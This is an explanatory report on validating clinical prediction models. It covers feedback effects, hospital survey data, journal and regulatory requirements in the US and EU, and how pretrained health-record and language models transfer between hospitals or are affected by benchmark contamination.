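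These are simulations, and the size of the effect in real hospitals is not well known, but the situation is common. For example, Scotland's public health service gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that when developers built the fourth version, doctors could already see scores from the third and may have acted on them. If a high score led a doctor to prevent a frail patient's admission, that patient could then appear in the new training data as low risk.

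Feedback can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy only to patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. The model predicts a poor chance for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get the treatment, even though these tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These patients now die sooner, as predicted, and the c statistic rises.

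Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, a hospital can tell from a change in the c statistic whether a model is helping or harming patients, if it knows how doctors treated them before launch. When a model directs treatment to high-risk patients and nobody received the treatment before, a falling c statistic means that the model is helping, because the high-risk patients now do better. The same fall means harm if everybody was treated before, because low-risk patients have lost a treatment that they needed. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no input and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, so real hospitals will seldom get such a clear answer. In the same setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after launch has changed no outcomes and is useless for treatment decisions.

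### Ways around the feedback problem

The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's scores for some randomly chosen patients and evaluate the model on them alone. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires current data on care without it, which such a group supplies. However, these patients lose whatever benefit the model brings, and this objection grows stronger as the model becomes part of normal care. Evaluation also takes longer with a hold-out group. If the hospital with 20 events a month withholds scores for a tenth of its patients, the seven months in the earlier example become almost six years.

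Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that uses all the patients. In the example above, it amounts to adding the prevented complications back:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + complications prevented / alerts = 0.15 + 30/200 = 0.30

The number of complications prevented is the treatment's average effect multiplied by the increase in its use after launch. If 200 more patients received the treatment, and it lowered their risk by 15 percentage points on average, it prevented 30 complications. In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment effect. If the analyst had believed that the treatment lowered the risk by 10 points, the corrected share would have been 25%. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient, so it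 cannot be used for scores that are recalculated throughout a hospital stay.

Adding treatment as another input does not solve the problem. Doctors treat sicker patients more often, so the model may learn that treatment raises risk, which would move its predictions even further from the observed outcomes.

Another approach is to test whether the model improves care instead of whether it still looks accurate. Cluster-randomised trials are the best way to do this, but Balcarcel and colleagues note that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a less demanding design for models that hospitals keep updating. It compares patients just above the treatment threshold with those just below it. The two groups are nearly alike except that the first gets the treatment, so a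 difference in outcomes is probably due to the treatment. The result applies only to patients near the threshold.

A hospital can record how often clinicians act on a model's alerts, which requires no statistics and helps it interpret a drop in apparent accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that if clinicians nearly always act on the alerts, the drop may be a sign of success. If they mostly ignore them, the model has little influence on outcomes, and the drop is more likely to be real.

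### What hospitals do

The best figures come from surveys of American hospitals. Chang and colleagues analysed the answers for 2024 (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Of the hospitals surveyed, 71% used predictive models integrated with their electronic records. Among these users, 82% had evaluated at least a few models for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after launch. The shares are lower for hospitals that did so for all or most of their models: 71%, 57% and 58%. The first two had been 63% and 44% a year earlier. (The University of Minnesota gives 61% and 44% from a separate analysis of the 2023 survey.)

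These answers probably overstate how many hospitals test models themselves. Only about half of those invited responded, usually through the chief information officer, and 15% of users did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy. The question also counted tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes because a sister hospital had tested the model, which Youssef and colleagues would not accept as local validation.

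The table compares types of hospital in 2024. The last three columns cover hospitals that use predictive models and did each check for all or most of those models. Critical access hospitals are remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds.

| Hospitals | Use predictive models | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
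| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Belonging to a system matters far more than size in whether a hospital tests models for accuracy. The share that does so is 9 percentage points higher among large hospitals than small ones, and 35 points higher among hospitals in a system than independent ones. A likely reason is that a system can pay for one team of analysts to serve all its hospitals, though the looser wording of the question may account for some of the gap.

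A later survey found that the divide in use persisted in 2025. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that, among hospitals of similar size, location and finances, those in a system were 24 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use predictive AI. Critical access hospitals were 8 points less likely to use it than other similar hospitals. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 74% had models from the supplier of their records system.

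An independent hospital with 25 beds may see two relevant events a month. At that rate, it would need almost six years to detect the error in the second row of the waiting-time table. If such a hospital had to carry out a full local validation, it would in practice either go without the model or approve it after a test with too few events to reveal a problem. It can still check that the inputs arrive and mean what the developers intended, and it can monitor the alert rate. For calibration and discrimination, it has to depend on results pooled from similar hospitals, which only a supplier, a health system or a public body can collect. Few manufacturers have arrangements for this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

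## What do journals, regulators and accreditors require?

Hospitals that cannot test a model thoroughly depend on evidence that others had to produce. Journals, regulators and accreditors ask for such evidence but seldom state which patients it must cover. De Hond and colleagues collected seven statements on validation from academic guides, public bodies and a research funder. One guide calls for internal validation as a minimum and external validation "whenever possible", without specifying whether that means a later year, another hospital or another kind of patient. De Hond and colleagues suggested rewording all seven statements, and in five they added the intended period, clinical population and environment.

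### Journals that insist on an outside dataset

Some journals publish a new model only if the same paper tests it on data from another source. These journals accept any other source, so researchers choose which kind of generalisation to test, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that they can choose a favourable one.

The covid-19 model that researchers tested on 24 cohorts illustrates roughly how much selective reporting could matter. If a developer tried it at five such hospitals and reported only the best result, the reported c statistic would average about 0.83 instead of 0.77, because the best of five results lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The paper would meet the journal's condition but overstate performance at a typical hospital by about 0.06.

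The demand for external validation can also make the model worse, because a developer without a second source has to hold back part of the development data for testing. Collins and colleagues point out that when the split is by date, a model developed on the older years reflects outdated care, while one developed on the recent years is tested on how well it would have predicted outcomes in the past.

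Collins and colleagues advise against splitting data by date when a model is first built, and recommend leaving external validation to later studies. A hospital can still follow the advice to test its own model on later patients by building the model on all its records and then running it in silent mode on the patients who arrive next.

Editors have a reason for the policy. They can't easily check whether a developer repeated every modelling step in each bootstrap sample, or whether the same patient ended up in both the training and test data. Testing on data from another hospital makes such overlap unlikely. But full reporting of the methods would expose much of this careless work with less effort than obtaining an outside dataset.

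### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist of 27 items for authors to report when they develop or test a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. It replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, which already included developers' method of internal validation. Authors have to state where their data came from, why they chose it and how representative it is, along with its dates, the type of care and the number and location of the centres.

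Authors who test a model must also describe how the test data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility criteria, inputs and outcome, which in effect means describing part of the validation gap. If the data come from several centres, authors should report how much performance varied between centres. Van Calster and colleagues recommend TRIPOD-Cluster, an extension of the original checklist, for such studies.

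TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting. A paper can satisfy every item and still describe a test on 40 unsuitable patients, although readers would be able to see the problem.

PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging the studies themselves, mainly for systematic reviewers. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, grouped under participants and data sources, inputs, outcome, and analysis. Reviewers use the answers to rate the quality of the development and the risk of bias in the test. A test is biased if a flaw in the study distorts the performance estimate, for example because the inputs contained information that only became available after the moment of prediction.

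Reviewers rate applicability separately, by asking whether the patients, inputs and outcome match their own question, so the same study can receive different ratings. Any reviewer would give a careful test of T-MACS in Sydney a low risk of bias, but a reviewer for a London hospital would be more concerned about its applicability than one for a Sydney hospital. Of the tools that journals and reviewers use, this rating comes closest to targeted validation, because it doesn't rank tests in a fixed order from near to distant.

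The original 2019 PROBAST gave external validation more weight. It advised reviewers to consider rating a new model as high risk of bias if nobody had tested it externally, unless the development data were very large and the developers had validated it internally. An author who wanted a good rating for a model built on a few hundred patients therefore had an incentive to find a convenient outside dataset, just as an author facing a strict editor did.

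### Devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Each device has an intended use, which specifies the condition and patients it is for. Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, said in a speech that developers must train AI on data that reflect the intended use population and should validate it in that population (MedTech Dive, 2026).

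This principle is close to targeted validation, but an intended use usually specifies a type of patient, not a hospital. Data from a few hospitals might represent adults with chest pain nationwide fairly well but give little information about how much a model's performance varies between emergency departments.

The FDA's detailed recommendations are in its January 2025 draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft covers design, deployment, maintenance, what companies should submit for review, and monitoring after launch, including for drift. In April 2026 the FDA was still working through comments on it. An FDA list of planned documents puts the final version on the "B-list", the lower of two priority levels. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI guidance was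 among the plans for the 2027 fiscal year.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) analyses the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2020. Only 41 summaries gave the number of test sites, which was one for four devices and two for eight. Companies had tested 126 of the 130 devices only on retrospective data.

The FDA knew more than these counts show, because its reviewers see more than the public summary. The counts do show what a hospital could find out before buying. Two sites are too few for a useful prediction interval.

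Sample sizes were also modest, with a median of 300 patients among the 71 devices whose summary gave the number. If one in ten patients had the condition, a test on 300 would include 30 events, short of the 100 that Steyerberg treats as a minimum. Companies can reach 100 by including extra patients with the condition. This leaves the c statistic roughly unchanged but makes the average predicted risk uninterpretable unless the analyst corrects for the extra patients.

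The FDA also has guidance on planned changes to a device. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the final version to August 2025. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes the changes a company expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

The plan can include changes that differ between hospitals, so a company could get advance permission to reset a model's intercept or alert threshold at each site. The evidence then concerns the updating procedure, and each hospital still has to check the version it receives. Without a plan, a significant change to an authorised model can require a new application, which discourages the regular updating that drift makes necessary.

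The FDA has done less to regulate performance in use. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices after launch, and its discussion paper on generative AI (FDA, 2026) also covers monitoring. Both are requests for comment and impose no requirements.

Many prediction models never come before the FDA, and at the start of 2026 the agency widened the group of decision support tools that it does not treat as devices. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, that Congress write separate rules for models that a university hospital builds for its own patients, so that they are neither unregulated nor subject to the same rules as commercial devices. Such rules could require evidence from the hospital that built the model, which is the evidence its patients need.

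### Devices and high-risk AI in Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires software devices to perform "in line with their intended use" and follow the state of the art in "verification and validation". De Hond and colleagues, who quote these requirements, consider the second phrase vague because it could mean internal validation, a test in another country or anything between. The regulation also requires a clinical evaluation of every device, and an independent body checks the manufacturer's evidence for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

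Hospitals that build a device for their own patients can avoid much of this procedure, but they must not pass the device to another legal entity and must justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. The exemption suits a model like the one at Futoma's hospital A, but it ends if hospital A gives the model to a separately owned hospital B.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI, including AI medical devices that need an independent check. It comes closer than the device regulation to specifying a kind of generalisation. Training, validation and test data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, take account of the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting in which people will use the system. For a model sold in Poland and Portugal, this is a reason to ask for data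 relevant to both countries.

The Act does not set a required number of sites or a minimum sample size. It uses "validation data" in the machine-learning sense and calls the data for the final test "testing data". A clinical researcher who overlooks this terminology could submit the wrong dataset as evidence.

The Act also places duties on organisations that use such systems. A hospital that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and must monitor the system in operation.

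The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Until these requirements apply, the EU's medical device regulation remains the main source of validation duties for these models.

### What developers must disclose in the United States

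American hospitals get many of their models with their records software, and a federal certification programme covers that software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. These include the intended population, the training data, the validation method, the performance and the monitoring plan (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

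The rule distinguished performance in data from the same source as the training data, in outside data, and in the hospital's own data, which few official documents do. But it required disclosure, not testing, so a developer with no outside or local results could mark them as unavailable, though a hospital could at least see that they were missing.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the programme, has now withdrawn the requirement for these "model cards". Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed them along with 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops the model cards and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, that duty included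 audits of how developers monitored drift. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. As of early December, the disclosure duty therefore still applies for about three more weeks.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments on this part of the proposal opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee models.

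The commenters have the stronger argument on validation. A c statistic from another hospital is useful to a purchasing committee but not to a nurse at the bedside. The division of labour that the ONC describes also leaves a gap, because the FDA does not review tools that are not devices, and a rule against discrimination does not require a model's predicted risks to be accurate on average.

### Accreditation

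In June 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, to spread good practice in AI. The Joint Commission (2025) aimed to reach more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations.

The first joint guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI calls for the kind of evidence that Youssef and colleagues want. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should ask suppliers how they validated a model and whether local validation is possible, then keep testing the model. The summary of the guidance in a 2026 *JAMA* commentary, *New guidance on responsible use of AI*, includes the instruction to "test on local data" and the advice to request model cards from suppliers.

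The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance is not binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. CHAI describes the policies on local validation and monitoring as "to be flexibly interpreted" by each organisation. Detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification were to follow, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance*.

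This flexibility is sensible for a hospital with two relevant events a month, which is too few for a full validation. But it also allows a hospital with 100 events a month to look at a few dozen alerts and record that it has validated the model locally.

### Where the requirements miss the intended use

Futoma's hospital A would have trouble publishing its infection model in a journal that requires validation at another hospital. A study on hospital A's own later patients would justify using the model there, but the journal's editors would not count it as external.

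The usual requirements are too weak for a company that sells to many hospitals. A test in the intended population can still be reported as one pooled figure, which may overstate the model's performance, as it did for the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues. A buyer needs the result for each site and the spread between sites. TRIPOD+AI recommends that journal articles report both, but many of the public summaries that Wu and colleagues read did not.

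A hospital that buys a model can require the supplier's disclosure in the contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and again with every update. A large health system has the lawyers and bargaining power to insist on this, but an independent 25-bed hospital, which most needs results from elsewhere, is least able to get them.

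## Do the same distinctions hold for large pretrained models?

Developers of a model such as T-MACS choose an outcome and then fit weights solely to predict it. A pretrained model, also called a foundation model, is a large neural network trained on millions of health records, or on vast amounts of ordinary text, to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next diagnosis code or the next word. Its clinical task is chosen only after this training.

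A hospital can use such a network for prediction in several ways. It can use the network to turn each patient's history into a list of numbers, then fit an ordinary regression to those numbers using local outcomes. It can generate many continuations of a patient's record and count how often the outcome appears. Or it can give a general language model the patient's notes and ask for a diagnosis or a risk. In the last two cases the hospital fits nothing, and all the development data belong to a supplier who may not disclose them. The hospital may then be unable to tell whether a test is internal or external, because that depends on how the test data relate to the development data.

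### Moving a pretrained record model

In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) took a network pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and tested it at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. They predicted eight outcomes, including death, a long stay and abnormal blood results. At each hospital they fitted a regression to the network's output and compared it with gradient-boosted trees trained only on local data. They also trained the network further on local records before fitting the regression. The table shows the average c statistics.

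| Hospital | Local trees | Stanford network, local regression | Further trained network, local regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SickKids | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 |
| Boston | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

The gain from using the Stanford network unchanged could have been due to chance, but the gain after further training could not. Both gains are averages, and results varied by task in a familiar pattern. The local trees were better than either version of the network at predicting a long stay, which depends on how a hospital runs its wards. The network helped most with predicting low blood sodium at SickKids, where there were only 92 cases of it.

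The pretrained network needed far fewer labelled patients. After further training on unlabelled local records, it matched the trees using 128 labelled examples, half of them patients with the outcome. This saves a lot of work where a clinician has to label each example by hand. It saves less time where the outcome is rare, because enough cases still have to be collected. High blood potassium affected 0.9% of SickKids admissions, so collecting 64 cases takes about 6,900 admissions. Testing the model with Steyerberg's minimum of 100 events takes more cases than the 64 used in training.

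Guo and colleagues also found better calibration than with the local trees, but this doesn't show that calibration transferred from Stanford. They fitted the regression to local outcomes, which sets the average predicted risk to the local level. They measured calibration as the average gap between predicted and observed risk, which is small for almost any model when few patients have the outcome.

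In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) later used the same Stanford network to predict length of stay for 81,371 admissions at a hospital in Pavia. The network accepts only the 26,249 codes that were most frequent at Stanford, so the researchers had to translate the Italian codes into them. They managed this for 98% of diagnosis codes, 69% of laboratory codes and 36% of drug codes, so the network had no information about most of the drugs in the Italian system.

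The best model that used the network explained 70.5% of the variation in length of stay (on a logarithmic scale). Much of this probably reflects differences between departments, since surgical patients stayed four days on average and rehabilitation patients 30. Within rehabilitation, the network explained 33%, while simple counts of each patient's codes explained 36%. In oncology, the figures were 16% and 17%. These results support the claim that the network's output was usable in Pavia after Nicora and colleagues had trained new prediction models on some 65,000 local admissions. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that the network generalises across countries.

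Delphi-2M is a better test of transport because it was run unchanged in a second country. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict more than 1,000 diseases and tested it on 1.93 million Danes. The average c statistic was 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 in later Biobank data. The c statistic for a single disease typically differed more between countries, by about 0.06, though some of that is chance. This estimate follows from the standard deviation across diseases (0.09 in each country) and the correlation between countries (0.76).

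There are good reasons to doubt that Delphi-2M's calibration would transfer as well. Biobank recruited people between 40 and 70, so its records contain no deaths before recruitment, and the volunteers were richer and better educated than the general population. The model also learned how Biobank had assembled its data. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher in people who already had another hospital record. Having a hospital record helps predict these diseases in Biobank, which mixes hospital, family doctor and self-reported data. In Denmark, the diagnoses came from the national hospital register, so almost everyone with a diagnosis would have a hospital record.

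These results are more encouraging than the general conclusion of *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) that such models routinely lose substantial performance when they move between institutions. The results differ partly because Guo and colleagues and Nicora and colleagues refitted the last step locally. It is still unclear how similar the old and new patients must be for adapting a shared network to work better than training a new one.

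### Records pooled from hundreds of health systems

Epic, which supplied the sepsis model, has pooled its customers' records in a database called Cosmos, which covers 310 health systems. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a network pretrained on the records of 118 million of these patients. It predicts the risk of an event, such as readmission, by generating possible continuations of a patient's record and calculating the share that contain the event. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models trained for each task, but it did worse for people being treated for high cholesterol.

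In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) describe the successor, which was trained on 172 million patients, with another 19.1 million held out for testing. For readmission within 30 days, its c statistic was 0.799, compared with 0.772 for the older version and 0.719 for a model built only for that task. Epic tested each version on 10,000 hospital stays. Because Epic split the data by patient and not by hospital, this is an internal validation. It can't show how performance varies between health systems or how the model would perform at one outside Cosmos. It isn't a temporal validation either, because the mortality tests start from encounters in 2022 and 2023, while the training data run to April 2025.

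Internal-external cross-validation would require training the network hundreds of times, which would cost too much. Epic could instead withhold a few dozen health systems from training once, which fits the exception Collins and colleagues make for models that are too expensive to refit.

A hospital that tests the model on its own archive could get results that are too favourable. Epic offers its Cosmos models to organisations that take part in Cosmos, so the hospital's own patients are probably in the training data, which includes about nine in ten of the patients Epic selected. Only outcomes after April 2025 are certain to be new to the model.

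Simulation also limits calibration in a way that regression does not. Nagarathnam and colleagues generated 60 timelines per patient to predict mortality, so the smallest nonzero risk the model can give is 1/60, or 1.7%. Even if the timelines were perfectly realistic, there would be a 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, chance that a patient whose true risk is 2% dies in none of them and gets a predicted risk of zero. At a threshold like the 2% in T-MACS, this would make the model useless without many more simulations.

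Discarding unfinished timelines adds another error. A timeline in which the patient dies counts as finished at once, whereas one without a death counts only if it reaches the end of the period. If 6 of 60 timelines contain a death and 10 others break off early, the reported risk is 6/50, or 12%. If all ten would have ended with the patient alive, the correct risk is 6/60, or 10%. Retries make unfinished timelines rarer. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) therefore recommends that developers report how often timelines fail to finish, alongside calibration and tests on different populations without retraining. Nagarathnam and colleagues themselves call for calibration in local settings before routine use.

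### Test questions in the training data

Leakage between training and test data is harder to trace for a general language model, because it occurs at a stage that the user can't inspect. Suppliers train these models on text from the internet, where public test sets circulate. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new test sets into code repositories, forums and derived datasets, so even a developer who wants to exclude them can't do so reliably.

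Some test questions come from text that a model may have seen in training. PubMedQA asks whether a medical study supports a yes, no or maybe answer to its research question. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each question comes from the title of a published article and that the article's conclusion determines the answer. A model trained on the medical literature may have read both. That paper's training data excluded every text that shared 13 consecutive words with a test question. This filter misses paraphrases, and outsiders can't apply it without access to the training data.

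Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for signs that language models had memorised medical exam questions by giving them only the answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded for about a quarter of the questions. Models were on average 7.4 percentage points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. But most correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the scores. The method is indirect, because a capable model can infer a question from distinctive choices, and a failed reconstruction does not prove that a question was new to the model.

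The question format affected accuracy much more than memorisation did. Across the twelve main models, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices, which a doctor asking about a patient wouldn't have either. Lucky guesses explain only about six of the 31 points, since a model that knew 76.4% of the answers and guessed among four choices for the rest would score 82.3%. Some questions may also have several defensible answers without the choices. The two models specialised in medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points.

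### Exams and real records

Exam questions contain little beyond the facts needed to answer them, whereas real records are long, repetitive and incomplete. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 language models on 87 tasks built from real clinical text in nine languages, including triage, diagnosis, prognosis and billing codes. Performance varied substantially between languages, specialties and tasks. Medical Economics (2026) reports that top models score about 92 on medical exams but that the best reached only 44.8 on BRIDGE.

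The gap does not measure how much performance a model loses between exam questions and clinical work, because the tasks differ and assigning billing codes is hard in its own way. The original study also tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Sze (2026), in *New study suggests AI is starting to outperform doctors*, reports that newer reasoning models beat doctors on complicated diagnostic cases closer to real practice. Both findings can be true, because someone who knew what mattered has already sorted the information in a written case.

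*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) avoids contamination by using a test that researchers can regenerate, so that models cannot have memorised it. The questions still don't come from any hospital's patients. The share of correct answers on an exam also doesn't measure calibration, which a model needs if doctors are to act on the risks it predicts. Exam writers favour rare diseases, so a model that judges how likely diseases are by how often they appear in exam questions would overestimate the rare ones in a clinic.

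There is less evidence on how the wording of a prompt affects clinical predictions. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that outputs vary with prompts and context. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave every model the same prompt, so their comparison is fair but doesn't measure the effect of wording. Note style probably matters too, and may have contributed to the Melbourne self-harm system's worse performance at a hospital with longer notes. A hospital can measure both effects with little effort by running several reasonable prompts on the same few hundred local records and counting how many patients cross the threshold.

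### When the supplier changes the version

Baydili and colleagues argue that evaluation must move from the single model to the integrated system. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to estimate each patient's risk of readmission from their five latest notes. Then a software upgrade starts storing automatic nursing checklists as notes, so the five latest no longer include the doctor's summary, and the predictions get worse even though the model hasn't changed. Validation should therefore cover the model version together with the prompt, the rule that selects the records, the rule that turns the answer into a risk, and the screen on which doctors read it.

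The model itself may also change. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that suppliers update the language models on their servers without notice, so Alpers and Westphal's assumption that the model stays fixed between development and use does not hold for these models. Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the exact version, settings and time of every request and limited their conclusions to those versions. A hospital needs the same log, and preferably a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes.

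A new version of a model can be better on average but worse for a particular use. Epic's newer network predicted readmission better than the older one but was slightly worse at predicting new cases of asthma. It also handles laboratory results differently. It places them in a patient's timeline when the laboratory reports them, so that no value appears before a doctor could have seen it, and sorts them into 30 ranges instead of ten. An intercept or alert threshold that a hospital set for the older version may not suit the newer one.

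The new test can be smaller than the original one if the hospital has kept its old predictions. For a yes-or-no alert, the difference in net benefit between two versions depends only on the patients they classify differently. Suppose the hospital runs the new version on 2,000 past patients at a threshold of 10%. It flags 70 patients whom the old version did not, and 5 of them had the outcome. It drops 50 whom the old version flagged, and 9 of them had the outcome. The new version therefore has 4 fewer true positives and 24 more false positives (65 − 41), so net benefit falls by (4 + 24/9)/2,000, or about 0.003. Staff had to check the outcomes of only those 120 patients to find that the new version was worse, although a difference this small could be due to chance. If doctors see the predicted risk itself, the hospital has to check calibration again in all patients.

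Running an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers avoids unannounced changes to the model, but it may reduce accuracy. In the exam study, the smaller models that fit on such machines scored 8.7 percentage points lower on average than their larger versions.

### Which ideas need restating

Most of the reasoning about one-task models concerns the patients and the decision, so it applies unchanged to large pretrained models. Case mix still alters the c statistic, differences in local baseline risk still affect calibration, and a test set with 20 events is still too small, however much data the model was trained on.

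Internal validation covers less for a pretrained model, because a hospital can repeat only the steps it carries out itself. If it fits a regression to the output of the Stanford network, bootstrapping corrects for the regression's optimism but not for any advantage that comes from the network having been pretrained on some of the same patients. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the patients before any local training began.

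External validation needs a stricter definition for large pretrained models. Data from a different hospital are not enough if they were public when the supplier collected its training text. A language model trained on published analyses of MIMIC, for example, would already have been exposed to information about that dataset. But records of the testing hospital's own patients from last month can't have been in the training data of a model released last year. A later test at the same hospital, which many methodologists consider weaker, can therefore be less prone to contamination from training data. If the supplier doesn't disclose when its training data end, the hospital has to test on patients seen after it received the version it is testing.
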